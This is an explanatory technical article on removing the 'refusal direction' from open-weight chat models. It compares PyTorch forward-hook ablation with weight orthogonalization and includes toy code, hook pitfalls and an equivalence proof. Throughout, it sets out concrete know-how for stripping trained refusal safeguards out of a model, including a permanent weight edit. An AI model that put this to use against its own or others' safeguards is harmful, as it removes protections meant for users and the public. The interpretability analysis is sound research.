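# Removing a refusal direction from a language model: forward hooks at inference compared with weight edits

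## Weights, activations and the refusal direction

Developers train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to decline some requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal depends on a single direction in each model's internal activations. Without that direction, the model largely stops refusing. Someone with full access to a model can remove the direction either by using code that alters the activations every time the model runs, or by editing the weights once, after which the model runs as usual. How closely the two methods match depends on what a language model computes between a prompt and the next word.

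### The forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to prediction. The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the architecture of GPT-3. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table, the embedding matrix. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that the rest of the network adds to. A stack of layers follows. Each layer adds to the stream twice, once from an attention block and once from an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. For the token at position i, one layer does this:

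```
mid[i]  = x[i]   + Attention(x[1], ..., x[i])
next[i] = mid[i] + MLP(mid[i])
```

Tokens affect one another only in the attention block. The block computes a query vector for the current token, and a key and a value vector for that token and every earlier one. The dot products of the query with the keys pass through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares summing to one, and these shares set how much of each value goes into a weighted average. An output matrix then maps the average back to the width of the stream. The MLP block works on one token at a time: a matrix, a simple nonlinear function, and a second matrix whose output joins the stream. (Real models also rescale the vector before each block uses it. This step, layer normalization, is missing from the two lines above.)

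After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final token's vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one, so a reply of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and does no processing of its own. Blocks "read" from it through one linear map and "write" to it through another. Everything in the stream therefore comes from the embedding matrix, an attention output matrix or the second matrix of an MLP block, along with positional embeddings and bias terms in models that have them. The matrices in this group are the writer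 matrices, and a weight edit meant to keep something out of the stream has to deal with all of them.

The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Its width runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. The individual coordinates have no particular meaning, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore usually look for directions, which are fixed combinations of coordinates, rather than single coordinates.

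All the matrices above consist of weights. Training sets these weights, which are then saved in a file and stay the same for every prompt. The vectors that pass through the matrices are activations, which the network computes anew for each input. GPT-2-XL, an older model used in much of the early steering work, has 1.5 billion weights and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide, so each token produces a vector of 1,600 activations at each layer. The file contains the weights but not the activations, so a saved weight edit is included in every copy of the file, whereas code has to change the activations again each time the model runs.

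### What refusal training is for

A language model trained only on general text continues whatever text it is given. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses requests that would help someone do harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional refusal training as teaching the model to comply fully if the prompt is safe and refuse outright if it is not.

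That boundary is brittle. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when asked a neutrally worded question about pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same information. Models can also refuse harmless prompts. Safety training sets tend to pair harmful prompts with stock refusal phrases, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) hypothesizes that models come to associate those phrases with surface wording as well as intent, so alarming vocabulary in a harmless prompt can trigger a refusal.

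OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. The new method, "safe-completion" training, calculates the reward by multiplying an answer's helpfulness score by its safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a partial but safe answer can earn more than a flat refusal. The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied predate this change, and a model that can hold back to different degrees may not separate refusing from complying as cleanly as they did.

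Refusal training is one safeguard among several. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy of defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, because each can fail. In tests, sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives filters on a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a deployment safeguard. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers decide whether to use such filters. The safeguards trained into the weights come with the download, so it matters how easily they can be removed.

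### Concepts as directions

The idea that a direction can represent a concept, now called the linear representation hypothesis, is older than chat models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in a small language model's word vectors, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector separated male words from female ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses the hypothesis by writing a hidden state h as a sum of vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, one for each concept present in the input.

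In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples, since several language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and some arrange numbers in a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because it allows for features that are not directions. Arithmetic on one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

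Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this sort is meaningful only when the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data are specified. A network trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the feature must be specified. Researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to recover the board from the network's hidden states. The probes were 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at distinguishing the pieces of the player to move from the opponent's. The network did encode the board linearly, but in terms of whose turn it was rather than the colour of the pieces.

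The survey also separates two claims that are often confused: that a feature is linearly decodable, so a probe can find it, and that the network uses the feature, so changing it changes the output. A probe can support only the first claim. This distinction matters for refusal because activations on harmful and harmless requests would likely differ simply because the requests do. Only an intervention can test whether moving activations along that difference changes what the model does.

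### Steering before the refusal direction

Researchers had already been intervening on activations for some years. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to push a language model's activations towards a chosen attribute. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, which required a new optimization run for each vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed vectors without optimization. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then added a multiple of the difference to the activations of an unrelated prompt, a method they called activation addition. With a wedding vector at its best setting, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding words, compared with about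 2% without it.

A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, because the two prompts differ in more than the property of interest. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs. Both members of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, and only the answer letter at the end differed, with one letter matching the behaviour and the other its opposite. (The conference version, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), lists the first author under another surname.) They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, on chat models that had already gone through safety training. On 50 held-out questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78. Adding the refusal vector raised this to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56.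 Adding the vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, instead lowered the same model's average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

Turner and colleagues also classified earlier work in a table by how researchers obtained their vectors and whether they changed weights or activations. For vectors obtained from differences between prompts, the weights cell was marked "N/A". A year later, Arditi and colleagues used a method that closely fits that cell, deriving a direction from contrasting prompts and using it to edit the weights.

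### The refusal direction and two ways to remove it

Their starting point is a difference in means. Take a set H of harmful instructions and a set B of harmless ones, run the model on both, and record the residual-stream activation x(t) for each instruction t at the same place in the network. Then

```
μ = (1/|H|) Σ x(t)  over t in H
ν = (1/|B|) Σ x(t)  over t in B
r = μ − ν
r̂ = r / ‖r‖
```

The length of the vector r is the distance between the two averages. Scaling r to length 1 gives its direction, r̂. If changing activations along r̂ changes whether the model refuses, r̂ is a refusal direction.

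Suppose a toy network has a stream three numbers wide, with μ = (4, 5, 1) and ν = (1, 1, 1). Then r = μ − ν = (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). For an activation x = (2, 1, 5), the component along r̂ is the dot product r̂ᵀx = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

Activation addition with a negative sign subtracts r and gives (−1, −3, 5), whose component along r̂ is −3. This subtraction lowers the component by 5 whatever its initial value. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) describes the convention that positive multiples of r move activations towards the harmful average and promote refusal, while negative multiples promote compliance. Directional ablation removes the activation's whole component along r̂, which is 2 here, and gives (0.8, −0.6, 5), whose component is 0. If an activation has no component along r̂, ablation leaves it unchanged, while subtracting r gives it a component of −5.

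The harmless average ν in this example has a component of 1.4 along r̂, which ablation would also remove. Subtracting r from the harmful average gives exactly ν, while ablation gives a different vector, with no component along r̂. People sometimes call both operations "removing the refusal direction", but only ablation literally removes it.

The refusal direction r̂ also depends on which prompts go into the two averages, so different prompts can give different refusal directions. Besides refusing for safety reasons, models decline questions they cannot answer, such as questions about people who do not exist. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of refusal in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They used 213 sets of four matched prompts, with each set containing one prompt of each kind and a harmless near-copy of each. They computed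 a mean difference for each kind in six models. At the layer where the two directions agreed best, the cosine between them was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated.

Son and colleagues add that 0.92 to 0.95 of each unit-length direction lies along a common axis, but this restates the same finding, because the angle between two unit vectors determines their projection onto the line halfway between them. The asymmetry in their probe results is more informative. Probes trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, while probes trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above guessing. So the two kinds of refusal have a large shared component, and each also has a component of its own.

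There are two ways to remove r̂. Directional ablation replaces every residual-stream activation x with x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) while the model runs. This can be done with a forward hook, a function that the PyTorch software library calls after a part of the network has computed its output. Weight orthogonalization replaces every writer matrix W with W − r̂r̂ᵀW before the model runs, so that no block can write along r̂.

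Arditi and colleagues state that the inference-time hook and the weight edit are equivalent, and they derive this for the complete version of each. In practice, a hook may cover only some layers or tokens, or may add a fixed vector instead of the projection used in the derivation. An edit may miss one of the components that write to the residual stream. When exactly are the hook and the edit the same operation, and what differs when they are not?

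## How a forward hook changes a PyTorch computation

PyTorch's documentation and source code show what a hook does, and a reader with PyTorch installed can check this on a small network in a few seconds.

PyTorch builds networks out of modules. A module is a Python object that holds weights and has a function, `forward()`, which computes an output from an input. Modules can contain other modules. A transformer is one large module that contains a list of blocks, and each block contains modules for attention and the MLP. According to PyTorch's introductory guide *Modules* (2026), users can add hooks to modules they did not write. A researcher can therefore change what a downloaded network computes without rewriting its code.

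### From the call to the returned value

Code normally runs a module by calling it like a function, as in `net(x)`. Python then calls the module's `__call__` method, which runs `forward()` and the hooks. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, explains that hooks depend on this indirection. Because users reach the module author's `forward()` through `__call__`, PyTorch can do extra work before and after `forward()` runs.

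PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.module* gives the exact sequence. If there are no hooks of any kind, `__call__` goes straight to `forward()` and returns the result. Otherwise it takes these steps:

1. It runs the forward pre-hooks. Each one receives the module and its inputs, and may return replacement inputs.
2. It runs `forward()` on whatever inputs the pre-hooks left.
3. It runs the forward hooks. Each one receives the module, the inputs and the output, and may return a replacement output.
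4. It returns the output that the last hook left.

(Training adds backward hooks, which deal with gradients and play no part here. A compiled model takes a different route through `__call__`, which matters mainly for serving.)

In a stack of blocks, the loop in the larger network's own `forward()` receives the value from step 4 and passes it to the next block. If a hook has replaced the output, the next block and everything after it compute from the replacement. The original output is gone unless other code kept a copy.

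In step 3, a forward hook receives the inputs as changed by the pre-hooks, because `__call__` overwrites its own variable in step 1. A forward hook that compares a module's input with its output will therefore use the changed input.

### Registering and removing a hook

One line attaches a forward hook to a module:

```python
handle = module.register_forward_hook(hook)
```

Here `hook` is an ordinary function with the signature `hook(module, args, output)`. The positional inputs arrive in `args`, always as a tuple, while `output` is exactly what `forward()` returned. If the hook returns `None`, PyTorch keeps the output. If it returns anything else, that becomes the output. In the source code the whole rule takes two lines:

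```python
if hook_result is not None:
    result = hook_result
```

Those lines don't compare the new value with the old one, so a hook can return a tensor (an array of numbers) of the wrong shape and PyTorch will pass it on. Any resulting error comes from a later module that cannot handle the value.

By default, a forward hook receives the module's positional arguments but not its named ones. If the calling code passes the input by name, as in `block(hidden=x)`, `args` is an empty tuple and a hook that looks up `args[0]` fails. If the hook is registered with `with_kwargs=True`, PyTorch calls it as `hook(module, args, kwargs, output)`, where `kwargs` is a dictionary of the named arguments. One of PyTorch's tests, in *test module hooks*, uses such a hook to read a bias from `kwargs` and add it to the output. A hook that reads and edits only the output does not need this option.

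Calling `handle.remove()` deletes the hook from the module's table of hooks, and later calls to the module run as they did before the hook was added. In a PyTorch example, the first output number of a single small layer is −0.5059. It changes to −1.0980 with a pre-hook and a forward hook attached, and returns to −0.5059 after both hooks are removed.

Until someone removes it, the hook runs on every forward pass, and so again for each new token of a reply. (If the software keeps a KV cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, each pass after the first usually contains only the newest token, so a hook that picks out tokens by their position in the tensor has to allow for that.)

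PyTorch did not always let a forward hook replace an output. A user who asked *Why not modify forward hook output?* on the PyTorch forum quoted the documentation: "The hook should not modify the input or output." Another user, in *Modify output forward hooks*, had read the documentation for version 1.1.0 as permitting this, but found source code that raised an error whenever a hook returned a value. That older code still passed the hook the actual output tensor, so the hook could overwrite its values in place.

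PyTorch's *add mutation support for forward_pre_hook and forward_hook (#22285)* let forward pre-hooks replace a module's inputs and forward hooks replace its outputs. The developers wanted this for quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision, so that they could insert conversion steps around a module's `forward()`. A later change, *Improve type hints for Module forward hooks (#92061)*, updated the type hints to match. Old forum answers against changing outputs in a hook describe the behaviour before #22285.

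### A toy network with a removable hook

The program below builds a residual network with random weights and no attention or vocabulary, so its outputs are meaningless. A forward hook performs directional ablation on the residual stream by projecting a random direction, used in place of r̂, out of the second block's output.

```python
from contextlib import contextmanager

import torch
from torch import nn

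class Block(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, width):
        super().__init__()
        self.up = nn.Linear(width, 4 * width)
        self.down = nn.Linear(4 * width, width)

    def forward(self, x):
        return x + self.down(torch.relu(self.up(x)))

class ToyNet(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, width=8, depth=3):
        super().__init__()
        self.blocks = nn.ModuleList([Block(width) for _ in range(depth)])
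        self.readout = nn.Linear(width, 5)

    def forward(self, x):
        for block in self.blocks:
            x = block(x)
        return self.readout(x)

@contextmanager
def project_out(module, direction):
    unit = direction / direction.norm()

    def hook(module, args, output):
        u = unit.to(device=output.device, dtype=output.dtype)
        return output - (output @ u).unsqueeze(-1) * u

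    handle = module.register_forward_hook(hook)
    try:
        yield
    finally:
        handle.remove()

torch.manual_seed(0)
net = ToyNet().eval()
x = torch.randn(2, 4, 8)     # 2 sequences, 4 tokens each, 8 numbers per token
direction = torch.randn(8)
saved = {name: p.detach().clone() for name, p in net.named_parameters()}

with torch.no_grad():
    before = net(x)
    with project_out(net.blocks[1], direction):
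        during = net(x)
        same_weights = all(torch.equal(saved[name], p)
                           for name, p in net.named_parameters())
    after = net(x)

assert during.shape == before.shape
assert not torch.allclose(during, before)    # the output changed
assert same_weights                          # the weights did not
assert torch.equal(after, before)            # removal restored the output
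```

In the hook, `output @ u` takes the dot product of each token's vector with the unit direction `u`, which gives one number per token. `unsqueeze` adds a dimension so that each number can multiply `u`, and the hook subtracts the resulting vectors from the output. The subtraction creates a new tensor and leaves the original unchanged.

The function `project_out` is a context manager, a Python construct that pairs a setup step with a cleanup step. The hook exists only inside the `with` block, and the `finally` clause removes it when the block ends, even if the code inside crashes. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, offers the same arrangement for its own hooks, which are built on PyTorch hooks. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* warns that temporary hooks added outside such a block are not removed automatically and can remain active in later runs.

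The assertions at the end check three things. The first is that the output changes by more than rounding error while the hook is active. This catches a hook that never ran and the common mistake of computing a new tensor but not returning it. In the second case, the hook returns `None`, and PyTorch keeps the old output without raising an error.

Next, the program checks that every parameter exactly equals its saved copy. It does this while the hook is still active, because that is when a hidden change to the weights would matter. The saved copies must be made with `clone()`. According to PyTorch's documentation, `state_dict()`, the usual way to get a model's weights, returns references to them. A "before" snapshot made of references would change along with the weights, so the check would pass even if the weights had changed.

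Last, the output after removing the hook has to match the original exactly. On a CPU, the same program normally repeats the same arithmetic in the same order, so exact equality is a fair test. Some GPU operations give slightly different results from run to run, so in those cases it makes sense to first measure how much two runs without hooks differ.

None of the assertions tests whether the direction is absent from the stream at the end of the network. The hook removes it only from the second block's output, and the third block, whose weights are unchanged, can write a new component along the same direction.

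### Before a block, inside it or after it

In the line `return x + self.down(...)`, the `x +` part is the skip connection, which carries the block's input past the block's own computation. A hook can act before the block, on the output of the sublayer, or after the block has added the two together. In the toy network these are three different registrations (the first takes a function with the signature of a pre-hook):

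```python
net.blocks[1].register_forward_pre_hook(pre_hook)   # stream entering the block
net.blocks[1].down.register_forward_hook(hook)      # what the block adds
net.blocks[1].register_forward_hook(hook)           # stream leaving the block
```

The earlier three-number example, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), shows how much the choice matters. The activation x = (2, 1, 5) has a component of 2 along r̂. Suppose a block receives x and adds m = (1, 3, 0), whose component along r̂ is 3. Without a hook, the stream after the block is x + m = (3, 4, 5), with a component of 5.

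| Where the hook projects out r̂ | Stream leaving the block | Component along r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (3, 4, 5) | 5 |
| Before the block | (0.8, −0.6, 5) + m′ | whatever m′ has |
| After the sublayer | (1.2, 1.6, 5) | 2 |
| After the block | (0, 0, 5) | 0 |

Only the hook after the addition removes both the component of 2 already in the stream and the component of 3 that the block writes. A pre-hook on the block removes the 2, but the block then computes from a different input, so it adds a different vector m′ instead of m, and m′ may also have a component along r̂. The sublayer hook removes the 3, but the 2 from earlier layers passes unchanged along the skip connection.

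The sublayer hook is also the one that acts in the same place as the matching weight edit, since both change only what a block adds to the residual stream.

In the toy network, each block's output goes directly into the next, so projecting after the second block is the same as projecting before the third. The two methods differ at the ends of the stack, because a hook after a block cannot project the stream that enters the first block, and a pre-hook on a block cannot project the stream that leaves the last one.

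A pre-hook on a sublayer changes only that sublayer's input. If it returns a new tensor to `self.up`, the sublayer computes from the edited version, but the skip connection still carries the old one, so the stream keeps its component along r̂. A pre-hook meant to edit the stream will therefore fail to do so if it is attached one level too deep.

The stream between attention and the MLP, which appeared earlier as `mid`, is harder to hook in a real transformer block. PyTorch hooks attach to modules, but the addition that produces this stream is often an ordinary line in the block's `forward()`, with no module to hook. TransformerLens solves this by making each of its named hook points an `nn.Identity` module, which returns its input unchanged and exists only so that a hook can attach there.

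`mid` and the attention output have the same shape, so a hook on the wrong one would run without error but give a different experiment. `mid` is the residual stream after attention, which also includes everything that earlier layers added. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the name `attn.hook_out` twice, once for this stream and once under the attention module's own hook points, with a different older name each time. The documentation of candle-mi, a Rust library, lists one hook point for the attention output and another for the residual stream between attention and the MLP. Printing the vector with and without the skip connection added is a quick way to tell which one a name refers to.

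### Hooks that never run

The simplest way to bypass a hook by accident is to write `net.blocks[1].forward(x)` instead of `net.blocks[1](x)`. A direct call to `forward()` "silently ignores" the hooks, according to a warning in PyTorch's source. Both calls return the same output when there are no hooks, so the mistake can go unnoticed in working code.

A related failure occurs when a module exists but nothing calls it, so its hook never runs. In a forum thread titled *Issue with Registering Forward Hooks in a Transformer*, a user wanted the output of a linear layer inside PyTorch's attention module. The reply explained that the attention module uses that layer only for error handling, and recommended hooking the attention module itself. A layer can appear in a network's printed structure and hold weights the network depends on, while other code does the multiplication. A counter in the hook,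 checked after one forward pass, shows whether the hook ran.

### Hooks that stay too long or run twice

PyTorch gives each registration a new identifier and a separate entry in the module's table, even if the function is the same. A notebook cell that registers a hook therefore adds another copy every time it runs.

A duplicate hook changes the results of some operations but not others. In the three-number example, subtracting r = (3, 4, 0) a second time moves the component along r̂ from −3 to −8. Repeating a projection changes nothing apart from rounding, because the first pass has already removed the component. A duplicated projection hook therefore looks correct while it is active, but if someone removes only one copy, the other will still affect measurements meant to serve as the unmodified baseline. If the notebook also stored each new handle under the same variable name, the earlier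 handles are lost, and reloading the model is the easiest fix. The toy program's final assertion is meant to catch such leftover hooks.

A file made from `state_dict()` contains the model's weights and buffers (stored tensors that training does not adjust) but no forward hooks, so anyone who loads it gets the network without the hook. Copying the whole Python object also copies its tables of hooks. If someone runs `copy.deepcopy(net)` inside the `with` block, the copy keeps the hook after the handle removes it from the original.

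Global hooks run for every module in the program. In the toy network, a projection hook registered globally would also run on the output of `up`, and the dot product would fail because that output has 32 numbers instead of 8. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, global hooks are intended only for debugging and profiling.

A module's hooks run in the order they were registered, and each receives the output left by the previous one. Suppose one hook projects out r̂ and another adds r. Starting from (2, 1, 5), the final component along r̂ is 5 if the projection runs first and 0 if the addition runs first. A hook that only records activations stores the edited vector if it runs after the edit and the original if it runs before. Registering a hook with `prepend=True` puts it at the front of the module's own list, but global hooks still run before it.

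### Tuples, in-place changes and precision

Many modules return several values as a tuple. An attention module, for example, may return its output and its attention weights. The toy hook would fail immediately on such a module because a tuple has no `device` attribute. To fix this, the hook can edit the first element, assuming it holds the activation, and return a new tuple with the other elements unchanged. If the hook returned only the edited tensor, the calling code would probably fail when it tried to unpack the missing elements.

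The opposite mistake, taking `output[0]` when a module returns a plain tensor, is harder to notice. The hook then gets the first sequence in the batch instead of the first item of a tuple. In the toy network, this turns a 2 × 4 × 8 tensor into a 4 × 8 tensor, and the remaining layers process it without an error even though half the batch is missing. The program therefore compares shapes before values.

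Some modules return a single tensor, and others return a tuple. One transformer layer in PyTorch's documentation returns a single tensor of the same shape as its input. Hugging Face's guide to *model output tracing* describes a recorder with an optional index for choosing an element of a module's output tuple. A library can also change what its blocks return between versions, so it is worth checking the output's type inside the hook.

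If a pre-hook returns a single tensor, PyTorch wraps it in a tuple and uses that tuple as the complete set of positional inputs. A block that takes two positional inputs then receives only one.

In-place changes overwrite the numbers in an existing tensor instead of making a new one. In a forward hook, a line such as `output[..., 0] = 0` changes the result even if the hook returns `None`, because PyTorch keeps using the same tensor. TransformerLens describes changing a tensor in place and then returning it as the common pattern, and this usually works for a single experiment without gradients.

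Overwriting a tensor in place causes problems when other code uses the same tensor. In the toy block, `self.up` receives the same tensor object that the skip connection adds afterwards. A pre-hook on `self.up` that overwrites its input therefore changes the skip connection too, whereas one that returns a new tensor does not. Even a forward hook on `self.up` can do this. PyTorch's documentation notes that changing the input at that stage has no effect on `forward()`, but this is true only of the hooked module's `forward()`, because the surrounding block has not yet added `x`. On the first block, the overwritten tensor is the `x` that the user passed in. The final assertion would then fail even after a correct removal, because the third run would start from a different input. During training, PyTorch may also need the original values to compute gradients, and it raises an error if it finds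 that something has overwritten them.

The last group of errors concerns the direction's device and number format. Calling `net.to(...)` moves a network's weights and buffers to another device, such as a GPU, or converts them to another number format. The direction in the toy program is neither a weight nor a buffer, so `net.to(...)` doesn't change it, and the hook converts it to match each output. Someone who writes a custom module for the projection can instead register the direction as a buffer, so that `net.to(...)` moves or converts it with the weights. According to the PyTorch documentation, the `state_dict` includes such a buffer by default and omits it if it is registered with `persistent=False`.

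Without the conversion, a matrix product of tensors on different devices or in different formats normally fails at once. Elementwise multiplication of tensors in different formats runs, because PyTorch converts the less precise tensor to the other's format. A hook that multiplies a 16-bit output elementwise by a 32-bit direction therefore returns a 32-bit tensor, and the error appears one module later, when a layer with 16-bit weights receives that tensor.

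Rounding causes small errors even when the formats match. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. A direction converted to bfloat16 no longer has a length of exactly 1, and the subtraction leaves a small component along that direction. A test that this component is zero therefore needs a tolerance suited to the format. The hook can reduce the error by doing the projection in 32-bit arithmetic and converting only the result, though that conversion also rounds.

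## What the algebra proves about hooks and weight edits

Whether a weight edit can replace a hook depends on what the hook does to the activation. A hook might subtract a fixed vector or remove the component along r̂. These two operations can give the same result for one activation and different results for another, and they correspond to different edits to the model file.

### Fixed subtraction and projection

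Two coordinates are enough to show the difference, so the examples from here on drop the third and use r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). For the activation x = (2, 1), directional ablation works out as follows:

```
r̂ᵀx         = 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2
x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)  = (2, 1) − 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)
```

Subtracting the fixed vector 2r̂ = (1.2, 1.6) gives the same result as ablation only because x has a component of 2 along r̂. The activation (1, 0) has a component of 0.6. Ablation takes it to (0.64, −0.48), which has no component along r̂. Subtracting 2r̂ takes it to (−0.2, −1.6), which has a component of −1.4.

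Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, describe adding r and zeroing its component as ways of changing a single number, the multiple of r that an activation contains. They object that addition ignores how much of the component is already there, so the same setting can leave two prompts with different amounts of it. They also object to zero as a target, since an activation with no component along r̂ may not be normal for the network.

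Marshall and colleagues therefore set the component to its average on examples without the behaviour, and add a chosen multiple of r if they want some of the behaviour back. With 1.4 as the average, as for the harmless requests in the earlier toy example, the three operations compare like this:

| Operation | Result for (2, 1) | Component | Result for (1, 0) | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 2r̂ | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (−0.2, −1.6) | −1.4 |
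| Ablate r̂ | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0 |
| Set the component to 1.4 | (1.64, 0.52) | 1.4 | (1.48, 0.64) | 1.4 |

Subtracting a single fixed vector cannot ablate r̂ from both activations, because one requires subtracting 2r̂ and the other 0.6r̂. The constant with the smallest average squared error is 1.3r̂, which leaves components of 0.7 and −0.7 along r̂. The same problem arises in *First-Order Steering* (2026), which translates trained weight changes into steering vectors. The translated change depends on the activation, so the method replaces it with the constant that fits best over a dataset.

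Although the amount that ablation removes varies, the rule for calculating it is the same for every activation. Ablation multiplies x by one fixed matrix:

```
I − r̂r̂ᵀ = [[ 0.64, −0.48],
           [−0.48,  0.36]]
```

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. A model's weights are also matrices, so the matrix that removes the refusal direction can be multiplied into them before inference.

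### The equivalence proof

Arditi and colleagues prove the equivalence by following the residual stream through one addition. Let x_pre be the stream before a writer matrix W adds to it, t the vector that W multiplies, and x_post the stream afterwards. In an MLP block, for example, t is the vector of neuron activations. The hook acts on x_post:

```
(1)  x_post  = x_pre + Wt
(2)  x'_post = x_post − r̂r̂ᵀx_post
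(3)          = (x_pre + Wt) − r̂r̂ᵀ(x_pre + Wt)
(4)          = x_pre − r̂r̂ᵀx_pre + (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t
(5)          = x_pre + (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t        if r̂ᵀx_pre = 0
(6)          = x_pre + W't
```

Line 2 defines directional ablation, and line 3 substitutes line 1 into it. Line 4 multiplies out the brackets and collects the terms containing t. The matrix in its last term is W', which replaces W in weight orthogonalization. The term r̂r̂ᵀx_pre is the component along r̂ that was in the stream before W's output was added. If that component is zero, line 4 reduces to the ordinary forward pass with W' in place of W.

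*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter derivation. It applies the projection only to the matrix's contribution, h = Wz, where z corresponds to t above, and obtains (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)z in one step. This is correct for the contribution, but it omits x_pre, and every condition on the result that involves the skip connection comes from x_pre.

Arditi and colleagues justify line 5 by assuming that ablation has already happened after every earlier contribution. The full argument is a proof by induction that compares two copies of the model processing the same text. One copy has the original weights and a hook after every addition to the stream, and the other has edited weights and no hooks.

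The hooked copy looks up a token's embedding and then projects r̂ out of it. The edited copy looks up the same token in an embedding matrix where r̂ has already been projected out of every vector. Both residual streams therefore begin with the same vector, with no component along r̂.

Suppose the two streams are equal and have no component along r̂ when they reach some block. The weight edit doesn't change the matrices that read from the stream, so both copies compute the same t. By lines 1 to 6, the hooked copy's stream after the block is x_pre + W't, which is also what the edited copy computes. This new stream has no component along r̂, because x_pre has none and r̂ᵀW' = r̂ᵀW − (r̂ᵀr̂)r̂ᵀW = 0 when r̂ has length 1. The same argument applies to every later block, so both copies pass the same vector to the unembedding matrix and give every token the same probability.

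The layer normalization at a block's input does not affect the proof, because both copies apply it to the same vector when computing t.

The toy numbers show the two routes meeting. Take W = [[1, 0], [2, 1]] and t = (1, 0), and let the stream be (2, 1) before any intervention. W contributes Wt = (1, 2). The hook route adds this to the stream and then projects:

```
x_post   = (2, 1) + (1, 2) = (3, 3)
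r̂ᵀx_post = 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2
x'_post  = (3, 3) − 4.2·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, −0.36)
```

For the weight route, the edited matrix is

```
r̂ᵀW          = (2.2, 0.8)
r̂r̂ᵀW         = [[1.32, 0.48], [1.76, 0.64]]
W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW = [[−0.32, −0.48], [0.24, 0.36]]
```

An edited embedding starts the stream at (0.8, −0.6) instead of (2, 1), and W't adds (−0.32, 0.24). The sum is (0.48, −0.36) again. (A hook after the embedding would also have changed (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6) before the block, and as long as t is the same, projecting twice gives the same answer as projecting once at the end.)

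Even when the outputs match, removing a hook restores the original network, while undoing a weight edit exactly requires a copy of the original weights. Nobody can calculate W from W' alone, because many matrices give the same W'. For example, [[1.6, 0], [2.8, 1]] differs from W only by a multiple of r̂ in its first column, so orthogonalizing it also produces [[−0.32, −0.48], [0.24, 0.36]].

### When an edit misses a writer matrix

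Line 5 needs r̂ᵀx_pre = 0, and this holds only if nothing has written along r̂ earlier in the network. If an edit changes W but not the embedding, the stream still starts at (2, 1). Keeping t = (1, 0), the edited model computes

```
(2, 1) + (−0.32, 0.24) = (1.68, 1.24)
```

with a component of 1.008 + 0.992 = 2.0 along r̂. W' has added nothing to this component, but it has not removed any of it either, so the whole contribution of the embedding goes on to the next block. A hook after the same addition would have removed it.

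A complete edit also replaces any output bias b with b − r̂r̂ᵀb. Arditi and colleagues leave bias terms out of their proof, but the same algebra applies. An unedited bias adds the same component along r̂ to every token at that layer, whatever the prompt.

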